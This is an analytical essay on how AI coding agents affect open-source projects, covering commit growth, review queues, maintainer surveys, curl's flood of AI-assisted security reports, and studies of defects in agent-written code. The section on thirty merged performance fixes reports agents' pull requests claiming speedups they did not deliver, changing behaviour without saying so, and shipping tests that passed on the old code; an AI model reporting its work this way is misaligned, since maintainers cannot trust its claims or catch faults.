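There is good evidence that developers make more commits after adopting AI tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, using Microsoft's records of when each one adopted an AI tool. Because adopters differ from other developers and may start using a tool just as they begin a busy project, the study paired each adopter with a developer from the same week one year earlier, matched on the previous twelve weeks of activity. Commits rose by a cumulative 180% for developers who had moved from autocomplete through interactive agents to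 autonomous ones, but releases rose far less.

They found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption, and they ran the same test on coding tools without AI as a check. This makes a real effect likely, although whatever led someone to adopt a tool in a particular week could still explain some of the result. The effect is also on individual developers, and most developers do not work on foundational components. RedMonk saw no measurable change in human contributions to the fifteen projects it studied.

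Khosravani and Mockus offer a more dramatic figure that carries much less weight. In four projects that adopted OpenHands, commits rose from 151 in the six months before adoption to 752 in the five months after, a fivefold increase. The monthly numbers show how fragile this is:

| Months from adoption | −6 | −5 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 | +5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
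| Commits in the four projects | 2 | 2 | 44 | 5 | 32 | 66 | 387 | 171 | 148 | 39 | 7 |

Just over half of the commits after adoption came in the first month, and the four projects together had only seven in the fifth. Two of the projects had no commits until the month before adoption, so they were probably just getting started. One of them belongs to the organisation behind OpenHands. There is no comparison group, and the archive's data for recent months is incomplete, which can distort a before-and-after count. The researchers present the figures only as description. They also looked at eight projects that had adopted Aider, and commits fell in three of them.

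New projects are hard to include in comparisons of activity before and after AI adoption because they have no earlier period to measure. For *From Conversation to Contribution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected saved AI chats from 1,240 open-source repositories. They had to leave 632 of these out of their before-and-after comparison because the first chat was at least as old as the repository's presence on GitHub.

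No published study appears to have isolated the effect of MCP. Demirer and colleagues group tools by how independently they work, and an agent in any group may or may not have used the protocol. Research on MCP mostly concerns the software that implements it. For example, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) examines host and client programs found by searching GitHub for telltale phrases and code libraries. This method finds projects that build on MCP, but not commits that agents sent to other projects through the protocol.

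Timing doesn't settle the matter either. Chidambaram and colleagues found that the growth of MCP-related repositories peaked in March 2026, yet agents' pull requests multiplied sixfold over the following six months. MCP could still have contributed to that increase, because a new repository usually means somebody built a server, and use of existing servers can grow without new ones. Calls through the protocol kept rising over the summer.

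A proper test would change the availability of MCP while keeping the developers, the agent and the model the same. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* describes a similar test in which the availability of a model changed. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available for three days, was suspended under a directive and returned in July. Its users named the model in 82.3% of their pull requests during those three days and in 0.9% during the suspension. These users' merge rate was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3).

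The researchers could do this because the pull requests included the model's name. Pull requests sent through MCP have no such label, so the test would be up to GitHub, which could release a new server feature to some accounts before others and count the pull requests from both groups. The companies that make host applications could run a similar test.

Until someone does, any estimate of MCP's own effect is a guess. The effect may well be small for developers whose agents already have a terminal. It could be larger for people who use a chat application and have never learned git, because a connector gives them a new way to submit changes, though they are also the least likely to be able to check the code.

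## What more submissions do to review

Agents have raised the number of proposals, and a person still has to read most of them. How much harder this makes a maintainer's week depends on how much spare time the maintainer had before. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a way to calculate the effect and explains why the same rise in submissions can go almost unnoticed at one project and overwhelm another.

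### Review as a queue

Suppose a project receives *a* submissions a week on average, and its maintainers could review *m* a week if they always had one to hand. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the average time from a submission's arrival to the end of its review is:

```
average time in the system = 1 / (m − a) weeks, as long as a is less than m
```

The average time a submission spends in the system depends on the maintainers' spare capacity, which is the gap between how many submissions they can review each week and how many arrive. With a capacity of 40 and 32 arrivals a week, the gap is 8, so a submission spends an average of an eighth of a week in the system, or 0.9 days. If arrivals rise by 15%, to 36.8, the gap shrinks to 3.2 and the average time grows to 2.2 days, two and a half times as long. At 40 arrivals a week, the formula no longer applies because the backlog grows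 without limit.

| Arrivals per week | Share of capacity in use | Average time in the system | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 0.35 days | 1 |
| 32 | 80% | 0.9 days | 4 |
| 36.8 | 92% | 2.2 days | 11.5 |
| 39 | 97.5% | 7 days | 39 |
| 40 | 100% | No limit | No limit |

Submissions wait even when maintainers have a fifth of their time free, because work arrives unevenly. If a submission arrived exactly every 5.25 hours and each took exactly 4.2 hours to review, none would wait. In practice, several arrive together, and the maintainer cannot use earlier idle hours to review them.

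The model assumes that submissions arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. It assumes a single queue, handled by one reviewer or a team that works as one. It also assumes that maintainers review every submission, don't pick the easy ones first, and have the same capacity however long the queue gets.

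No real project meets all of these conditions, and most of the differences make things worse. Submissions sometimes arrive in batches, for example. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) reports an estimate by Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week. Some now receive hundreds at once. If 200 extra submissions arrived at the example project, which has room for eight more a week, its maintainers would need about 25 weeks to catch up.

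A large team may also work as several small queues, because only a few people know each part of the code. If the example is split into four areas, each able to review 10 submissions a week and receiving 8, the project's totals are unchanged, but the average time rises from 0.9 to 3.5 days because a free reviewer in one area cannot help in another.

Submissions that are harder to check reduce *m*. If reviews take 11% longer, capacity drops from 40 to 36 and the average time doubles to 1.75 days, even with no extra submissions.

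Maintainers who fall behind may also start closing or approving submissions after a glance, which can turn away good work or let in unvetted code. Either decision shortens the queue, so a short queue doesn't prove that review is going well.

### What happened at 294 popular projects in 2025

*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* also measured submissions to 294 continuously active GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 stars, drawn from a directory of beginner-friendly issues. The data covers about 1.2 million pull requests and 0.8 million issues from January 2023 to December 2025, excluding those from accounts marked as bots.

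The study estimates what 2025 would have looked like without AI tools. It combines each week's activity across projects, giving busier projects more weight, and fits a Bayesian structural time series model to the data from 2023 and 2024. The model learns the usual level of a series and how much it varies, then projects both forward. The estimated effect is the difference between that projection and actual activity in 2025.

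| Contributors | Pull requests, against the projection | Merge rate, against the projection |
|---|---|---|
| All | +6.80% | −1.06% |
| Recurring | +6.91% | −3.45% |
| One-time | +5.84% | −18.18% |

One-time contributors are people who submitted exactly one pull request or issue to a project. Their merge rate fell by 18% in relative terms, or about nine percentage points, which implies a fall from roughly 50% to roughly 40%.

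In 2025, the projects together received about 520 more pull requests a week than expected, or 27,000 over the year. Recurring contributors sent about 497 of those 520, while strangers sent only about 25 more a week than expected. Because strangers had a lower merge rate, roughly 50 more of their pull requests a week went unmerged, which is less than one a month for the average project.

Few projects are close to the average, though. Kibana, a data dashboard made by Elastic, received 364 pull requests a week in 2024 and 545 in 2025. That increase equals about a third of the whole sample's excess over the projection, although the projection may have allowed for some of Kibana's growth.

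In the queue model, a 6.8% rise in submissions increases the example project's review turnaround from 0.9 to 1.2 days if it started with 32 submissions a week. If it started with 38, the same rise takes submissions above the 40 a week that the maintainers can review, and they never catch up.

The study has no control group, because AI tools reached all of these projects at about the same time. The estimated effect therefore includes the effects of anything else that changed in 2025, such as GitHub's own growth. The researchers also didn't observe which pull requests involved AI. They report probabilities above 99% for the pull-request results, which means the changes are unlikely to be ordinary weekly variation but doesn't establish what caused them.

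The start date is also a simplification. The researchers treated all of 2025 as the period after AI arrived, because complaints on Reddit, blogs and a mailing list for mentors clustered in that year. But developers had AI assistants before 2025, so the "no-AI" projection already includes some AI use. Agents also became much more capable during 2025, so the yearly average can hide a small effect in January and a large one in December.

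To check their method, the researchers ran a placebo test that treated January 2024 as the date of the change. They found no effect in the pull-request measures but significant effects in the issue measures, so something was already changing how people filed and closed issues. The issue results for 2025, which include 8.12% fewer issues than projected and a 3.40% lower completion rate, are therefore weak evidence about AI's effects.

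The merge rates don't fit together well either. One-time contributors sent between 5% and 6% of pull requests, both in the projection and in reality, so the overall merge rate should have fallen by about 4%, somewhat more than the rate for recurring contributors. The estimated drop is only 1.06%. Each figure has its own projection, so they need not agree exactly, but a mismatch this large makes the small changes hard to trust. The drop for one-time contributors is several times larger and probably real, whatever share of it AI caused.

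These data also end in December 2025, before agents' pull requests multiplied in 2026.

### What maintainers reported in 2026

The Linux Foundation's survey is more recent, but it records opinions and estimates. The foundation published the full report, with Sam Boysel as lead author, on 20 October 2026. The respondents were 234 contributors and maintainers, according to Help Net Security's *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*.

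In *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026), a report for the foundation, respondents estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality and AI-generated. The estimate was 31% in projects with more than 50 contributors. Of the maintainers of these large projects, 64% said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened review cycles. Burnout had replaced code quality as the main concern at large projects, while maintainers of smaller projects still worried most about quality.

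ITmedia's *「PRの25％はゴミコードだが、生成AIはOSS参加の障壁を下げた」 疲弊するメンテナンス現場に生じた“摩擦”* adds that 59% of maintainers had seen more contributions since generative AI arrived, and 69% in large projects.

Help Net Security describes the 25% as the share of submissions that are "low quality or AI-generated", which would include good AI-assisted work, but Carter's wording covers only submissions that are both. Respondents estimated the figure from what they had seen, and nobody checked the pull requests.

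The respondents were not a random sample either. The Linux Foundation recruited them with an online invitation and offered a discount on its training courses to those who finished. People with strong feelings about AI contributions may have been more likely to take part. The groups are also small. If, say, 60 respondents maintained large projects, the margin of error on the 64% would be about 12 percentage points, even in a random sample. The difference between 25% and 31% could easily be due to chance.

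Still, large projects plausibly have longer reviews. A project with 50 contributors may have only two people who can approve a change to its network code, and the other 48 don't shorten the queue for their approval. Large projects are also better known, so they attract more submissions from strangers.

Respondents who use AI estimated that it cuts their review time by more than 40%, Help Net Security reports, while most maintainers of large projects said reviews had become longer. Both can be true because a review cycle includes waiting as well as reading. A maintainer can spend less time on each change and still take longer to reach it if enough additional changes are ahead of it in the queue. Maintainers may also be spending the saved hours on other work. Carter reports that 66% of developers spend the time they save fixing technical debt, meaning old shortcuts in the code.

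### curl: from bad reports to too many good ones

curl is a tool and library for transferring data over networks, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In 2025 its maintainers were overwhelmed by bad security reports, and in 2026 by good ones. Both cases concern vulnerability reports. In January 2026 the project had not yet seen a similar flood of poor pull requests.

Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and still leads its development, began paying for confirmed vulnerability reports in April 2019 through HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports. The programme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in payments, which an outside fund covered. More than 15% of reports used to be real, but in 2025 the share fell below 5% while the number of reports rose. Stenberg attributed this to AI slop, to reporters misled by AI in less obvious ways, and to people who exaggerated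 whatever they found. He suspected that the money encouraged them, and the project stopped paying on 31 January 2026.

The project also moved its security reports to GitHub, but found GitHub's reporting feature unsuitable and returned to HackerOne on 1 March without resuming the payments. By late February, far fewer reports were arriving.

Reports then increased again, but their quality improved. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* on 22 April that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. That success rate was at least three times as high as before, so there were at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities. Nearly all the reports showed signs of AI use, including very detailed duplicates that people working alone would be unlikely to produce.

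When someone asked online what curl had done to get better reports, Stenberg replied, under his account name bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". This leaves out the end of the payments, which probably did reduce the junk. Reports fell in February, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026* noted that obvious slop was still less frequent than before the bounty ended. But ending payments would not make people find more real vulnerabilities. In an informal poll, developers from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the same trend, which better tools explain and curl's decision about its own bounty does not.

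A good report takes more work than a bad one. The maintainers have to verify it, judge its severity, write a fix, find out when the bug first appeared and write a public advisory, while keeping in touch with the person who reported it. By late May more than one report was arriving every day, four to five times the 2024 rate. *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that the backlog grows unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive, which is the condition in the queue model. Stenberg was working more than his usual 50 hours a week plus late evenings, and he worried about his teammates.

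Reports also arrived unevenly. On 14 May, curl received 18 in 24 hours, which Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026* compares to two months' worth two years earlier. He wanted to clear them quickly because another such day might come at any time.

Some reports also take far longer to review than the model would predict. On 8 December 2025, the curl team fixed a minor bug involving hostnames that begin with a dot and decided that it was not a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees the catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Stenberg had to defend the decision in February, May and June before MITRE agreed with him on 24 June. Because reporters can appeal, the project can't simply ignore real but trivial vulnerabilities.

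The number of vulnerabilities fixed in each release shows how much work got through:

| curl release | Date in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0 | End of April | 8 |
| 8.21.0 | June | 18 |
| 8.22.0 | 2 September | 9 |
| 8.23.0 | 14 October | 22 |

The dip in September followed a pause in July, when curl accepted no vulnerability reports except from customers with support contracts. Stenberg wrote that maintainers could again review pull requests that had waited while security work took all their time. Urgent reports thus slow down ordinary contributions even when the number of pull requests stays the same. Because many maintainers also took holidays, the number of open pull requests and issues rose at first, but it later returned to normal.

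The pause gave people rest but didn't change the rate at which reports arrived afterwards. Since 26 October the project has asked researchers to file low- or medium-severity vulnerabilities as public issues, keeping only the serious ones private. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity. Stenberg acknowledges that a public report takes as much work as a private one, and that attackers will learn about minor flaws slightly earlier. He hopes more people will share the work. In the model's terms, he is trying to raise *m* because he can't do much about *a*.

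Reports like these still make curl safer. One in September described the library's worst flaw in years, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. Anthropic's scanning software had found the flaw, so a project that discouraged all AI-assisted reports might have missed it.

### Why merge rates can rise overall and fall for outsiders

GitHub's figures show that core projects merged a rising share of agent-assisted pull requests during 2026, while the 2025 study found that strangers' chances of getting a pull request merged had dropped sharply. Both can be right, because the overall merge rate depends on who is submitting as well as on each group's merge rate.

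Suppose that developers working on their own projects make 600 pull requests in one year, and strangers send 400 to popular projects. The next year agents help the developers make 2,400, while strangers send 600:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' own projects | 570 of 600 merged (95%) | 2,280 of 2,400 merged (95%) |
| Strangers at popular projects | 200 of 400 merged (50%) | 240 of 600 merged (40%) |
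| Everyone | 770 of 1,000 merged (77%) | 2,520 of 3,000 merged (84%) |

The overall rate rises by seven points even though no group's rate rises and the rate for strangers falls. Something similar probably happens on GitHub, even within core projects, because many developers approve their own agents' work.

The figures also come from different periods. The study ends in December 2025, and better tools may have produced better pull requests since then, as happened with curl's security reports. Whether strangers' merge rates have recovered in 2026 is unknown, because GitHub's figure doesn't separate their pull requests from maintainers'.

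Poor quality may not be the only reason for the drop. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) describes three pull requests from someone with no known connection to his project, who had used Claude to correct spelling and grammar in code comments. The corrections were right and harmless, but Neil closed all three without a reply because he suspected that the person only wanted to improve a GitHub profile. Before agents, he might have taken a typo fix as a sign that a newcomer was becoming interested in the project. A low merge rate can therefore reflect suspicion as well as bad code, and some rejected contributors will have meant well.

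Neither rate measures how much work the maintainers have. In the example above, the overall merge rate improved during the year while unmerged pull requests from strangers rose from 200 to 360. Somebody at a popular project had to look at most of them.

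## Quality and upkeep of agent-written code after it is merged

A pull request that a maintainer closes takes up time once. A merged one becomes code that somebody has to keep working. This formula gives the number of defects that get through to users:

```
released defects = merged changes × defect rate × share missed in review
```

The defect rate is the average number of defects per change when review begins. Suppose a project used to merge 100 changes a month with a defect rate of 0.1, and its reviewers missed 20% of the defects. If it now merges 200 changes a month at the same defect rate, and the reviewers miss 30% because they have less time for each change, the number of defects released each month rises from two to six.

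| | Merged changes | Defects per change | Share missed | Released defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0.10 | 20% | 2 |
| Twice the changes, hurried review | 200 | 0.10 | 30% | 6 |
| The same, with half the defects per change | 200 | 0.05 | 30% | 3 |

Even if agents made half as many mistakes per change as people, the project would release 50% more defects than before. The defect rate would have to fall to a third of its old value to offset the increases in the other two factors. The formula counts a misspelt message and a security hole as one defect each, so it doesn't measure harm.

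Merged pull requests across GitHub grew about 2.4 times in the last year. There is less evidence about the share of merged changes whose problems were missed in review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories from December 2024 to July 2025. Projects merged agents' pull requests within two minutes, with no recorded review or comment, about three times as often as people's. Some developers may have read the code in their editor first, which leaves no trace on GitHub.

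Researchers who follow merged code count the defects that turn up later. That count depends on both the agent's defect rate and the share of defects that reviewers missed, so a low count may mean that the agent wrote good code or that a careful reviewer fixed it before the merge.

### Five agents compared with people

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 33,596 pull requests from five agents and 4,027 from people, all dated December 2024 to July 2025 and in repositories with more than 100 stars. Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for commit messages that indicated a revert, which undoes an earlier change.

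| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Median lines changed, all pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 63 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 495 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 96 | 11.4% |
| People | 3,035 | 52 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 76 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 61 | 14.5% |

Codex did better than people and Devin did worse. The other three differ from people by no more than chance could produce.

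The revert rates are probably too high for every group. Kraishan searched the history of the file that each pull request changed most, so a revert of somebody else's change to the same file would also count. The groups also come from different projects. The human pull requests are from the 810 repositories that had both human and agent pull requests, whereas the agents' are from all 2,807. Codex may therefore have had easier work, or projects where reverts are less common.

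Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests for text patterns typical of eight classes of security weakness. At least one pattern turned up in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Passwords or keys written directly into the code appeared in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, and constructs that run text as code in 0.2% and 0.8%. None of the eight classes was reliably more common in the agents' code as a whole. Claude Code was an exception among the products, with a pattern in 9.5% of its pull requests, but these were about eight times as long as other agents', which gave the search more lines to match. A match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code.

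After the merge, Claude Code's pull requests received nearly the same number of follow-up commits as people's. Claude Code looks best when these are counted per 100 changed lines, with a median of 0.5 compared with 5.3 for people, but almost all of that difference is due to its typical pull request being nearly ten times as long.

The companies behind all five products have released new models since July 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of which agent is best today. The wide spread between products is more likely to have lasted, which is a reason to distrust any single figure for "AI-generated code".

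### Why studies of the same agents disagree

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, searched the same collection of 2025 pull requests, AIDev, for repairs instead of reverts. They counted a later pull request as a repair if it was merged within 30 days, changed one of the same files and fixed a fault the first one had introduced. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of the pairs of pull requests, and a language model labelled the rest. Repairs followed 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for people's (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

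Codex, which had the fewest reverts in Kraishan's study, had the highest rate of follow-up fixes here, at 5.5%. Both results can be right, because a project that repairs a faulty change does not need to revert it. The gap between agents and people is small in absolute terms, at about 1.3 extra fixes per 100 merged pull requests. The fix counts leave out faults that users had not noticed within 30 days.

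Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, used newer data, covering every line that people and agents added to 182 active repositories between May 2025 and May 2026. They tracked each line until a later commit changed or deleted it. Agents' lines were changed or deleted about as often as people's overall, but after 180 days bug-fixing commits had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The rate of bug-fixing changes was 49% higher for agents, with a wide confidence interval of 5% to 112%. A security scanner also raised 14% more warnings per line of agents' code than of people's, and 51% more of the most serious kind. Kraishan found the opposite for security weaknesses, but used a cruder search and studied older agents.

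In Xia and Miller's data, the gap in maintenance burden between agents' and people's code was larger in projects that merged more pull requests without review. For each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges, the burden of agents' code relative to people's was about 6% higher. That fits the last factor in the formula, but together the six project characteristics they examined explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

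The choice of method can also change the result. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) analysed 854,139 lines from AIDev pull requests in 88 reasonable ways. Code from Copilot and other agents that a developer supervises lasted longer than human code in many of these analyses, and almost none showed the reverse. When the researchers treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses of Devin, which works more autonomously, showed that projects changed its code sooner than human code. But one commit can rewrite a thousand lines, so changes to different lines are often not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 showed a difference.

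They also repeated Xia and Miller's analysis on their own data and likewise found no overall difference in how long code lasted. Whether agents' code needed more bug fixes depended on how they sorted commits into types. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

How long code lasts is a doubtful measure of its quality. Developers may leave code alone because it works, because nobody uses it, or because they are afraid to change it.

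Some studies find that agents introduce fewer bugs than people. Khosravani and Mockus, whose snapshots run to April 2026, found that developers reverted Claude Code's commits 32% less often than human ones, but reverted OpenHands' commits 34% more often. They also checked which commit had last changed a file before a person fixed a bug in it. For three agents, that commit was the agent's only 0.33 to 0.56 times as often as expected from its share of all commits. This test counts only fixes by people, so it would miss bugs that agents both introduced and repaired. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents had opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own merged pull requests.

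*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traces bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the faulty lines. Agents' pull requests contained slightly fewer of those commits than people's.

These results do not support a large general difference between agents' and people's code. Agents' code from 2025 probably needed somewhat more bug fixes than people's code in the same projects, though this varied widely by product and project. Newer agents probably make fewer mistakes per change, since the security reports that curl received improved greatly in early 2026. None of these studies has followed code written by agents from the second half of 2026 long enough to show this.

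### Thirty merged fixes, run again

Counting later repairs misses faults that nobody found. For *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the merged code themselves. They identified 1,262 pull requests in which agents tried to make software faster, all opened before late October 2025, and chose 30 merged ones that changed a test and that they could build. They timed the software before and after each change, using three input sizes and twelve runs for each.

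Eighteen of the thirty fixes delivered the improvement their pull requests had promised. Three made the software faster, but by less than promised. The other nine brought no significant gain or slowed the software down.

The researchers then generated new tests for the changed code. In 14 of the 30 cases, the software's behavior changed in a way that the pull request didn't mention. In ten of these, the new version failed or gave a different answer on inputs the function was meant to handle. One change to a Java library replaced a slow search through a list with a faster one that needs the list to be in order. The new search missed entries that users had added in descending order, which the project later fixed. A rate limiter, which blocks clients that send too many requests, let blocked clients through again once more than 1,024 were active.

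The tests that came with the changes could not have caught much of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could run a pull request's tests on the old code, the tests passed there too, so they didn't show that the change had any effect. One test required a function to finish in 100 milliseconds, but the old version took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower and still passed.

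With only 30 cases, the share of all such fixes that change behaviour without notice could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 64%. The researchers didn't rerun any fixes by people in the same way. Performance work by people has similar problems, and the researchers cite an older study in which 16% of 98 JavaScript optimizations slowed the code on at least one engine.

Better agents will probably write faster code and better tests, but a maintainer who sees only passing tests will still have no evidence about the cases those tests leave out. A test that fails on the old code and passes on the new code would provide some evidence, whoever wrote it.

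### Projects before and after they adopted agents

Agents can also affect a project's code as a whole. As with individual developers, a before-and-after comparison can mislead, because a project may adopt agents just as it becomes busier. The January study *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) therefore compared changes in each adopter with changes in similar projects that had not adopted agents, a method called difference-in-differences.

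Suppose a project that adopts agents goes from 100 warnings to 150, while similar projects without agents go from 100 to 125 over the same months. Without agents, the adopter would probably have had 125 warnings, so the estimated effect is an increase of 20% (150 divided by 125) rather than 50%. This assumes that adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other projects.

To find similar projects, the researchers used each project's age and recent activity to estimate how likely it was to adopt agents in a given month. They matched each adopter with up to three projects that had a similar probability and the same main programming language. A project counted as an adopter from the month of its first pull request by an agent. Most adopters started between April and July 2025, and the data ran to November. The researchers treated projects that had already used AI-assisted code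 editors as a separate group.

| Average change against matched projects | Agents were the first visible AI tool (401 projects) | AI-assisted editors came first (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% | +3% |
| Lines added per month | +77% | −6% |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% | +19% |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

Static-analysis tools examine code without running it and warn about suspicious patterns. The complexity score rises with branches, loops and nesting, which make code harder to follow. Across the two groups, warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. The researchers adjusted for the amount of code, so growth alone shouldn't explain the increases.

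The speed gains faded in projects that already had AI editors. These projects made 16% to 28% more commits than the matched projects for about three months, then slowed until they made about 35% fewer in the sixth month. Projects that adopted agents as their first AI tool more than doubled their commits in the month of adoption, and six months later they were still adding many more lines than the matched projects. The rise in complexity persisted in both groups. This matters for the defect formula because code that is harder to follow should lead to more mistakes in later changes and make those mistakes harder for reviewers to find.

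The evidence is weaker for the 117 projects. In their column, only the rise in complexity is statistically distinguishable from zero, and their code was already more complex than that of the matched projects two months before adoption. Most of the projects were also small. Half of the larger group had 68 stars or fewer, so few of them can have been foundational components.

Results also varied between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divided the same adopters by whether their repositories contained configuration for AI tools, such as a file of coding rules. Among projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53% without such files and by 27% with them. The files may not be the cause, because projects that had them were also more popular and active, and some may have added them after adopting agents. A rough calculation from the published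 standard errors suggests the difference could also be due to chance.

Fang and colleagues, whose data on AI chats run to March 2026, found no general decline in quality in 608 projects after their first saved chat. The share of failed CI checks fell from 29.1% to 27.4%, and bug-fixing commits showed no lasting increase, but the median time to resolve an issue rose from about 7 days to 50. The projects were small, usually with one active contributor, and the study had no matched projects for comparison. Its result doesn't contradict the earlier one because it didn't measure complexity, and tests can keep passing while code becomes harder to change.

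Agarwal and colleagues studied adopters of 2025 agents. Newer agents may write simpler code, particularly if asked to, but they may also write more code, so the size of the effect in 2026 is uncertain.

### What a reviewer has to know beyond the changed lines

A change can be wrong for a project even if every line works. In 2025 Copilot proposed a new service for GitButler, a program for working with git, that would keep a user's name and email address in memory for 30 seconds to avoid fetching them repeatedly. The pull request included a passing test. Qi and colleagues report that a maintainer closed it within 90 minutes because the project's query system already had a cache. The changed lines didn't show this, so a maintainer who didn't know about the existing cache might have merged the service and left the project with two caches to maintain.

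*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, October 2026) measured how often reviewers point to code outside a change. Farrag's program compared the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the names of functions, files and other items that already existed in the repository. The pull requests date from December 2024 to September 2026, so they include recent agents. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named an existing item that the change had not touched. The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references, including any that describe code without naming it.

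Reviewers named outside items in their comments more often in larger repositories. The odds were 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in code files, so if 6.5% of comments named an outside item in one project, about 8.6% would in a project with ten times as many files. Most of the increase came between small projects and those with a few thousand files.

The same pattern appeared in reviews of people's pull requests. Agents received slightly more of these comments, but the difference was within the range Farrag had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Missing knowledge of a project therefore doesn't seem to be specific to agents, since newcomers have always lacked it and reviewers have supplied it.

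### Who can explain, repair or remove the code

Suppose a project merged a service like GitButler's, and a year later a user reports seeing an old email address. Someone has to explain why the service keeps data for 30 seconds. The author may have chosen that number after measuring something, or the model may have generated a plausible one. To fix the fault, a developer needs to know which parts of the program can tolerate slower or more frequent lookups, and to remove the service, they need to know what else depends on it. A contributor who wrote the service by hand could probably answer these questions, if the project could still reach them, but one who only typed an instruction to an agent may never have known the answers.

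In *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and discussions by software practitioners on cognitive debt, which they define as the gap between how well people understand software and how well their work requires them to understand it. Practitioners say it builds up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests, and makes later repairs harder. The review shows what practitioners worry about, but not how common the problem is. Developers relied on libraries and copied code they didn't understand long before AI. A gap in one person's knowledge does little harm if a colleague can fill it, but many foundational components have no such colleague.

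*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) provides some experimental evidence of the gap. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short Java method by hand and another with an AI chat assistant. The experimenter then planted small errors in both, such as a number off by one, and asked the participants to find them. On average, they were 20% faster and found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written by hand. Yet only 36% reported understanding their handwritten code better. Those who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code worst.

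The methods were short and the participants looked for the errors in the same session, so the results are weak evidence about a large component a year later. The assistant ran on Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025 that is much weaker than today's models. A better model makes fewer mistakes that force developers to read the code, which could widen the gap. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment with 54 students in which those who built a website with a coding agent could answer fewer questions about it than those who used a chatbot.

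This gap matters less when a maintainer merges a stranger's change, because the maintainer would not have written the code anyway. The project mainly loses someone who can answer questions about the code during review and perhaps later. The loss is greater when maintainers use agents on their own components. If a sole maintainer merges an agent's work without studying it, there may be nobody who understands that part of a widely used library.

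An agent can read old code and explain what it does, but it can't recover why somebody chose a 30-second limit if nobody recorded the reason. Some teams also hand repairs back to the agent. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a developer describes leaving bugs for the AI to investigate because the people involved can't follow the code. Such teams rely on tests to check the repairs. This can work well if the tests cover the behaviour that matters, but faults can get through when they don't, as with the ten faulty performance fixes.

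### The case that agents help with upkeep

The studies above compare agents' code with people's, but for many foundational components the realistic alternative to an agent's fix is no fix. About an eighth of the widely used repositories in the analysis of unmaintained packages were dead, and many others depend on one person with little time. An agent can write a missing test, replace a function that a new language version no longer supports, or investigate a five-year-old bug report. Perhaps nobody has ever volunteered for these jobs, and an imperfect repair can be much better than none.

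Agents can therefore improve a component even while releasing more defects into it. The defect formula counts only released defects, so an assessment of upkeep should also subtract those that changes remove. Suppose that in the example at the start of this section, one change in five repairs an existing defect and every repair works. Before agents, the project removes 20 defects a month and releases 2, a net reduction of 18. With agents, it removes 40 and releases 6, a net reduction of 34, so the component improves nearly twice as fast although released defects have tripled.

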